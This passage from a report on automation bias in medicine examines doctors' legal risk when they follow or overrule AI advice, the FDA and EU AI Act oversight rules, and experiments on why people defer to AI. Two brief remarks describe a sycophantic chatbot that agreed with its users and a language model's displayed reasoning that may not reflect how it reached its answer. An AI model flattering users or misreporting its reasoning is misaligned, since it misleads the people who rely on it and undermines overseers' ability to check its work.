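| Five times standard | Five times standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose also protected the doctor, but only about half as much, raising the rating by 0.68 points whether or not the AI recommended it. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose was therefore no safer than one who accepted it, because the 0.68 points gained for standard care did not make up for the 1.22 lost by departing from the advice.

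Both effects were smaller among American adults in 2023, at 0.42 points for the AI's backing and 0.29 for the standard dose. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean people had become less impressed by AI. Among German adults, the standard dose had a larger effect (about 0.3 points) than the AI's backing (about 0.2).

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians also considered both whether the dose was standard and whether the AI backed it. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect of the standard dose could be due to chance. The AI's backing had a clearer effect, averaging half a point. If court-appointed experts think like these physicians, German doctors have a legal reason to follow an AI even when its advice is unusual.

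These are ratings of reasonableness, so they don't show how often a doctor would lose a case. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, who would probably have testified at length about a fivefold dose in a real trial. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, expects the law to be much harsher on doctors who follow unusual advice. If the AI departs from the standard of care and following it harms the patient, "by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care", he says in Littrell (2026), *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*.

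As in the radiology cases, anyone who overruled the AI rejected good advice, because the treatment they chose instead did harm. The experiments therefore can't show whether people object to disagreeing with AI or to ignoring a correct warning, though the distinction matters little to a doctor worried about lawsuits.

### What patients think when the AI disagrees

Doctors may also want to avoid losing a patient's confidence. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex discussed their daily stresses and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy. An AI assistant called CareBot then gave a second opinion, either agreeing or disagreeing.

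When CareBot agreed, participants found Dr. Alex's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Disagreement increased perceived uncertainty most among people who believe that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than humans, as the machine heuristic predicts.

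It is reasonable to feel less certain when any two advisers disagree. The link with participants' beliefs about machines suggests that it also mattered that one adviser was an AI, but the experiment didn't assign those beliefs or include a second opinion from another human. Judging Dr. Alex lazy is harder to justify, because CareBot's disagreement gave no information about how hard the doctor had worked. Perhaps participants assumed that the AI had noticed something the doctor hadn't bothered to check.

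The experiment also measured impressions after a single conversation about everyday stress, so it doesn't show that patients would refuse a treatment or change doctors. But a doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to agree with the AI whenever the patient can see its answer. That pressure could exist even though patients often prefer a human's advice, as Landrum's participants did, because they can still be unsettled when an AI disagrees with their doctor.

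The researchers suggest two ways to soften the effect. Cheng Chen, the first author, proposes that doctors could mention that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. This may be tactful, but the patient might not realise that the AI's advice differed from the doctor's. S. Shyam Sundar, who named the machine heuristic, recommends explaining the difference openly. For example, a doctor could say that the AI was trained mostly on data from white Western patients and may not suit this one. If that is true, the patient has a reason to discount the AI's advice.

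### The health secretary's endorsement

On September 29, 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Felipe Millon, who leads OpenAI's government sales, made the same claim about malpractice at the summit. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the event.

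The next day, the American Medical Association and five other physician groups objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than doctors, or that doctors can't be trusted to decide without it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", but did not name Kennedy or anyone else.

Kennedy argued that a doctor with six minutes for a visit can't read a patient's record, which can run to a thousand pages. This is a claim about computational expertise, and it is a good reason to have software search the record. But being better informed about the record doesn't necessarily make the software more likely to be right. The comparisons in which o1 beat physicians at diagnosing from written records are stronger evidence for Kennedy's view, though they tested one model on particular tasks and he endorsed "AI" in general.

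An endorsement from a health secretary is a powerful authority cue because people expect a government to have checked what it endorses. It can make a poor tool seem as credible as a carefully tested one. The physician groups' objection relies on authority too, because they appealed to doctors' training and experience rather than comparing error rates. Both sides also have interests at stake, since AI companies gain if doctors feel obliged to use their products, and physician groups represent the people those products might replace.

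Statements that it is malpractice not to consult AI could eventually influence verdicts, even though they don't make it malpractice. Tobia and colleagues found that people's judgements of what is reasonable depend partly on what they think most doctors do, and predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, though in a "piecemeal" way. If officials and companies persuade future jurors that every competent doctor consults AI, it will be harder to defend a doctor who didn't, or who did and disagreed with it.

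### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support the professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

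The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how developers can meet the last criterion. They should state which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show what is known about the particular patient and what is not, such as missing test results. The guidance is not binding, so developers can choose another way to make independent review possible.

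The FDA uses the usual definition of automation bias and reasons that the bias gets worse in emergencies, when nobody has time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion and remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions count as "time critical".

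Rosbach's study partly supports this reasoning, because pathologists relied more on the AI when hurried, though its advice still helped them on average. If a doctor has no time to check such software, someone else needs to have done so beforehand, so the FDA's decision to regulate it makes sense.

The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, it suggested that automation bias may be more likely with one answer than with a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends one option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. The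 sepsis experiment doesn't suggest that lists are safer, since its physicians did at least as well with a single recommendation as with a list.

A more basic difficulty is that software can meet the criterion even if busy doctors rarely open the page that explains its recommendations, because the criterion concerns what the software enables doctors to do. Doctors who do open the page may still miss the problem, as clinicians in Jabbour's study did when heatmaps pointed to the wrong feature. The FDA also thinks it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model's displayed reasoning appears to show this, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

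These weaknesses matter most for software that processes text. The mammography and X-ray tools in earlier experiments analyse images, so the FDA counts them as devices however clearly their output is explained. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and test results could avoid FDA review altogether, on the assumption that the doctor will check its advice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

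The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

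Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The software provider must make people aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the hospital, where workload and organisation, which the provider doesn't control, can also cause it.

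They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias occurred would require establishing what the doctor would have decided without it. That is difficult even in an experiment, as the studies without an unaided group show, and a court would have only one decision by one doctor to examine.

Even full compliance with Article 14 might achieve little, because the article requires awareness of automation bias rather than better decisions. In Qazi's study, physicians trained in AI still scored lower when its advice contained planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Regulators could then expect providers to show that their designs help people reject wrong advice, an effect researchers can test.

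Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, and the rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that these rules cover most medical devices that use AI.

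The date may matter less than a separate proposal to reform Europe's medical device rules. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the proposal would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

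### Oversight when disagreement is risky

A doctor who never overrules the AI adds nothing to its accuracy, so a duty to oversee works only if doctors act on their doubts. The mock-juror studies suggest that the law could discourage them from doing so. Suppose that when a patient comes to harm, a doctor loses 75% of lawsuits after overruling a correct AI and 50% after following a wrong one. The 75% is close to the result for the brain bleed, and the 50% is only for illustration. A doctor who cared only about avoiding liability would then overrule the AI only if it seemed at least 60% likely to be wrong, the point at which the two risks are equal (40% × 75% = 60% × 50%).

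That would distort only close decisions. The effect could be much larger for alarms, because a doctor who follows a false alarm usually orders another scan, and few patients sue over that. If following a false alarm led to liability only 5% of the time, the same doctor would need to be about 94% sure that the alarm was false before dismissing it. Doctors should lean towards caution anyway, but fear of lawsuits makes them even more cautious. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", with costly tests and anxious patients.

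Little direct evidence shows how strongly this fear affects decisions about AI. Courts have set few precedents, and the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed dismissed most of their AI tool's marks despite the legal risk. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively. The survey covered liability in general, but it supports the paper's argument that legal pressure can change how doctors use advice long before anyone sues.

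Assigning a human overseer can also concentrate blame on that person. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. A hospital could satisfy an oversight rule by naming a doctor who lacks the time to check the AI and has little protection after disagreeing with it.

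In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a shield covered doctors who followed a faulty AI but not those who overruled a correct one in good faith, it could worsen the imbalance by making it even safer to follow the AI than to overrule it. The association also wants AI companies to disclose performance data. This could help doctors defend a reasonable disagreement with the AI, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew its error rate.

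Reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result seems to protect doctors from blame, but the experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice give less reason to think it protects patients from errors. Madeira and colleagues propose that institutions require clinicians to give reasons both when they follow high-stakes AI advice and when they override it. Requiring reasons only for overrides would give doctors another incentive to go along with the AI.

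## Which mechanisms the experiments establish

When a doctor gives up a correct diagnosis for an AI's wrong one, the final answer doesn't show why. Asking for a reason helps only a little. The residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues could pick "trust in AI over initial judgment" from a list, but they might have trusted the program because they thought it was unbiased or that computers are good at finding small marks, or because it had been right before.

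The experiments suggest six explanations for deference, and each predicts that a different change would make people defer more or less.

| Explanation | What should change deference if it is true |
|---|---|
| Belief in machine objectivity | News that the machine is biased, with its accuracy unchanged |
| Belief in computational expertise | News that the task does or doesn't suit a machine |
| Inference from a track record | A run of right or wrong answers |
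| Anchoring | Seeing an answer before forming one's own, whoever it comes from |
| Saving effort | Payment for accuracy, or an easier way to check |
| Fear of blame | A change in who has to answer for a mistake |

More than one of these mechanisms can apply to the same doctor, and they call for different remedies. A warning about bias, for example, won't make a doctor who is short of time slow down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two reasons people follow wrong automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they see the system as superior to their own judgement. Lack and colleagues emphasise the second and trace it to beliefs about objectivity, computing power and expertise.

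### What each design could separate

In the next table, "varied" means researchers changed a factor by itself, and "mixed" means they changed it together with another factor. "Measured" means they recorded it or asked about it without changing it. A dash means the design can't show how much the factor contributed.

| Experiment and result | Objectivity | Expertise | Record | Anchoring | Effort | Blame |
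|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra and colleagues: an argument seemed more objective from an "expert system" | mixed, measured | mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Dijkstra: people who accepted wrong advice reported less effort | – | – | – | – | measured | – |
| Logg and colleagues: people gave an "algorithm's" advice more weight | mixed | mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Castelo and colleagues: reading about algorithms' abilities raised reliance on an "intuitive" task | – | varied | – | – | – | – |
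| Gaube and colleagues (2021): the AI label made no clear difference to diagnoses | mixed | mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Landrum and colleagues: an "AI nurse" was no more credible than ChatGPT | measured | mixed | mixed | – | – | – |
| Chu and colleagues: people agreed more with an AI described as advanced | – | varied | – | – | – | – |
| Warnings about a sycophantic chatbot: its influence did not fall | varied | – | – | – | – | – |
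| Jones and colleagues: after feedback, a good record made wrong advice more persuasive | – | – | varied | – | – | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues: radiologists followed wrong grades after ten right ones | – | measured | measured | – | measured | – |
| Du and colleagues: a high AI-detection score lowered grades | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Rosbach and colleagues: hurried pathologists gave the AI more weight | – | – | – | – | varied | – |
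| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*: payment for accuracy reduced use of the AI | – | – | – | – | varied | – |
| Pesapane and colleagues: radiologists followed wrong grades about as often before and after deciding | – | – | – | mixed | mixed | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues: making people think first reduced overreliance | – | – | – | mixed | mixed | – |
| Kim and colleagues: two radiologists mentioned legal reasons for following alarms | – | – | – | – | – | measured |

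Du's row is empty because the experiment varied the advice but not its source, so it can't show why teachers followed the advice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study rated the AI's accuracy, but a high rating could come from general beliefs about machines or from the ten correct suggestions they had just seen.

Only one entry in the objectivity column is "varied". Changing a source label can't isolate the effect of objectivity, because it changes everything that people associate with machines at once. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, an experiment on assessments related to the 2024 Olympics, people felt slightly more confident when their information was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "expert". That could reflect belief in the AI's objectivity, its expertise, or both. The chatbot warnings did target objectivity, but the chatbot agreed with whatever its users had done.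 People who kept listening to it were keeping their own judgement, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would defer to an "objective" adviser who contradicted them.

There is better evidence that perceived ability matters. When Castelo and Chu changed what people read about an algorithm's abilities, people's reliance on it or agreement with it also changed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes similar research, in which how researchers presented human and algorithmic advisers affected how competent the advisers seemed, and then how people behaved. However, Castelo and Chu did not study doctors, who have their own knowledge to weigh against a flattering description.

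There is also strong evidence that a system's track record affects how much people rely on it. Besides their own experiment, Jones and colleagues cite several others in which people relied more on systems that they were told, or saw for themselves, were more accurate.

Anchoring is hard to isolate. Researchers usually test it by changing whether people answer before or after they see the advice, but answering first also takes more thought. Rosbach and colleagues inferred anchoring from the weight pathologists gave the AI's estimate, but that weight would be just as large if the pathologists had deliberately deferred to an AI they considered accurate. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiments, the anchor was irrelevant to the question, so people had no reason to defer to it. In a comparable test, researchers would show pathologists a percentage and tell them a computer had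 picked it at random.

Paying participants for accuracy tests the role of effort more directly. But the "I don't know" experiments did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so they can't show whether payment worked by making people check more. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants followed both correct and incorrect advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, which would make them more willing to follow any adviser.

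No experiment in the table varied how much blame participants faced. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues that came close. Participants used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Telling them that the AI might make mistakes led them to check it more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. But a reminder of responsibility is much milder than the prospect of a malpractice suit, so this result is only weak evidence about doctors.

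Social discomfort may also play a part. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites research in which people conformed to an AI partly because disagreeing with it felt uncomfortable. In its own experiment on moral judgements, an AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as human social pressure, and an AI that gave none had less. In interviews, many participants who had seen the AI's reasons mentioned its intellectual superiority, including its freedom from emotional bias. These remarks are consistent with an effect of perceived objectivity, but the experiment varied whether the AI gave reasons, not how objective it seemed. The reasons people give afterwards may also have had little influence on their choices.

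### Mediation analysis and its weak point

Researchers who want to know why a label works often ask participants what they believe about the source and then run a mediation analysis. Suppose an AI label raises perceived objectivity by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and, among people who saw the same label, acceptance of the advice is 10 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived objectivity. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated 5-percentage-point increase in acceptance due to the label's effect on perceived objectivity.

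Only the first figure is a causal effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not participants' beliefs about objectivity. The second is a correlation, which could arise because some participants trust technology in general more than others.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting half: perceived objectivity | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Trusting half: advice accepted | 60% | 65% |
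| Wary half: perceived objectivity | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Wary half: advice accepted | 40% | 45% |

Under either label, the trusting half rates objectivity 2 points higher than the other half does, and its acceptance of advice is 20 points higher. Dividing 20 by 2 gives the 10 points of acceptance per point of objectivity. The label raises acceptance by 5 points, and the analysis attributes all of that increase to perceived objectivity.

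Yet the same numbers could arise if perceived objectivity had no effect on acceptance. General trust in technology could explain the difference between the two halves, and the label could have raised acceptance by making people think the source was better at calculating. Researchers can ask about general trust and adjust for it, but they can't measure everything that might affect both perceived objectivity and acceptance.

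Liking a piece of advice can also lead people to believe that an expert wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists assessed psychological advice without knowing who had written it. About 94% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert, whoever had actually written it. They couldn't tell the AI's advice from the expert's, so some may have liked a piece of advice first and then concluded that an expert had written it. When Meincke and colleagues revealed or hid who had written ethical advice, the expert's rating relative to the AI's changed by only about 0.4 points out of 7. The tasks and measures differ, but a belief that people form themselves can clearly appear to have a much larger effect than one that researchers assign.

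Studies of trust have the same weakness. Romeo and Conti describe research on dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, in which people's general inclination to trust affected overreliance through their trust in the particular AI. Trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. But researchers can't assign someone a general inclination to trust, so even the link between that inclination and trust in the particular AI is a correlation.

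Testing rival explanations makes a mediation argument more credible. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice, and considers five alternative explanations for its main result. According to one, people who see themselves as experts might accept more advice because an AI that gives it less often seems more reliable. However, abstention did not significantly raise these participants' confidence in the AI (*p* = 0.49). This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the experiment could have missed a small effect.

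### Changing the beliefs directly

A stronger design would randomly vary what doctors believe about the AI. Some doctors could read that its developer earns a fee for every biopsy, and others that the developer earns nothing from biopsies. Each doctor could also be randomly assigned to read that the AI had been right in either 90% or 70% of past cases. If the fee reduced acceptance at both levels of accuracy, perceived objectivity would be a likely cause. Doctors might also suspect that a developer with a financial stake exaggerates the AI's accuracy, so researchers should ask them how accurate they think it is.

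Other doctors would receive the same advice from a human consultant with the same fee and record, and everyone would see both right and wrong advice. Because the fee and record would match, any remaining effect of the label would have to come from something else people believe about machines.

Such an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 55%, if each person made one decision. Having each doctor judge many cases would reduce that number.

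Recent experiments have used parts of this design. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) compared human and artificial agents that behaved the same way. In their first experiment, 113 people watched another participant or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. The observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the human's at 46, even though the two were equally accurate and fast.

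In their last experiment, 57 participants first watched two algorithms and saw whether each answer was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then both were right 65% of the time, without feedback, and participants still thought that the one with the better initial record seemed more confident. The initial record therefore caused this impression. But participants received no advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the impression would make them defer.

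In another of their experiments, which did involve advice, 52 people gave their own answers and then saw the choice made by either a previous participant or an algorithm "built and trained" for the task. They were more willing to change their answers when the choice came from the algorithm. This experiment used a label and did not vary the record, so the evidence that a record shapes beliefs comes from a different experiment than the evidence that a label shapes deference.

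A medical task gave a different result. In two experiments by van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, members of the public saw X-rays of limbs, each with advice that a bone was or wasn't broken. They agreed or disagreed as quickly as they could. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second, for both kinds of adviser. (A coding error made the human advice slightly more accurate in the first, at 67% compared with 64%.)

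| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 | 46 |
| Human adviser | Other participants | Trained radiologists |
| Agreed with right advice | 82% | 84% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 26% | 22% |
| Extra time taken with AI advice | 90 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds |

In the first experiment, the label made no clear difference to agreement. In the second, people agreed with right advice about unbroken bones 92% of the time when it came from "radiologists" and 88% when it came from "AI", but there was no significant difference for broken bones. Describing the human adviser as a specialist rather than a stranger therefore made little difference. One reason may be that people could see the answer for themselves, because the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to spot. Colombatto and Fleming, by contrast, made their task hard enough that people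 were often wrong, which gave them more reason to care who was advising them.

Van Maanen and colleagues also used response times to look for a cause. In their model, people gather evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one of the two reaches a threshold. If people doubted an AI's information, evidence for agreeing should build up more slowly. If they were only more cautious with an AI, the threshold should be higher. The results favoured caution, but less strongly in the second experiment, where the estimated probability of a higher threshold for AI ranged from 31% to 83% across the four kinds of response. People's readiness to agree with either adviser had an effect 5 to 30 times as large as the label's.

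*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) followed the label's effect over time. At first, people adopted investment advice about equally often from a "human" (56%) and an unexplained algorithm (57.7%). Over the first week, adoption of the algorithm's advice rose to 16 percentage points above the human's. After the advice failed on day 7, adoption fell back to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human. The label may therefore affect first impressions less than it affects how people interpret a good record. Perhaps people think an algorithm's success is more likely to continue than a person's. However, the gap on day 7 is only one comparison from a longer experiment, and the later recovery in adoption did not differ significantly between the two advisers.

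A study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti also describe, tried to change radiologists' attitudes toward AI directly. The radiologists read either positive or negative information about AI before interpreting mammograms with its help, but which kind they read made no significant difference to their decisions. Either their attitudes had little effect on their decisions, or a short text was not enough to change those attitudes.

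### How often researchers test causes

Systematic reviews are better at showing how much harm wrong advice does than at explaining why people follow it. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made clinicians 26% more likely to reach a wrong judgement, but that figure combines every possible reason for following the advice.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* gives the clearest count of which factors researchers have tested on clinicians. It covers 45 studies published up to May 2025, some of which appear in more than one row here.

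| What the study examined | Number of the 45 studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' expertise | 34 |
| Explanations | 19 |
| Right and wrong advice separately | 13 |
| Clinicians' attitudes before using the AI | 11 |
| Stated certainty of the AI | 2 |
| Order of the AI's advice and the clinician's answer | 1 |
| Time limits | 1 |

The review does not list perceived objectivity or fear of blame among the factors studied. Only five studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, although a mediation analysis of deference needs at least the first two. The count leaves out studies with fewer than 30 participants, such as those by Dratsch and Rosbach.

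Three of the 11 studies of attitudes, including Gaube's, compared acceptance of AI and human advice. In the other two, clinicians accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a human. The review attributes this to negative attitudes towards AI, but the effect of the labels alone can't establish that.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. They excluded studies that did not explore the psychological causes of the bias in enough depth, so their selection can't be used to estimate how common studies of those causes are. The experiments most often measured agreement with wrong AI advice, which detects overreliance but doesn't distinguish between its causes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which tested novices, so the results may not apply to specialists.

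Clinicians' beliefs could also change as they learn how often a tool is right. Only one of the 45 studies in the scoping review followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so none could repeat with them what Jones and colleagues did with the public.
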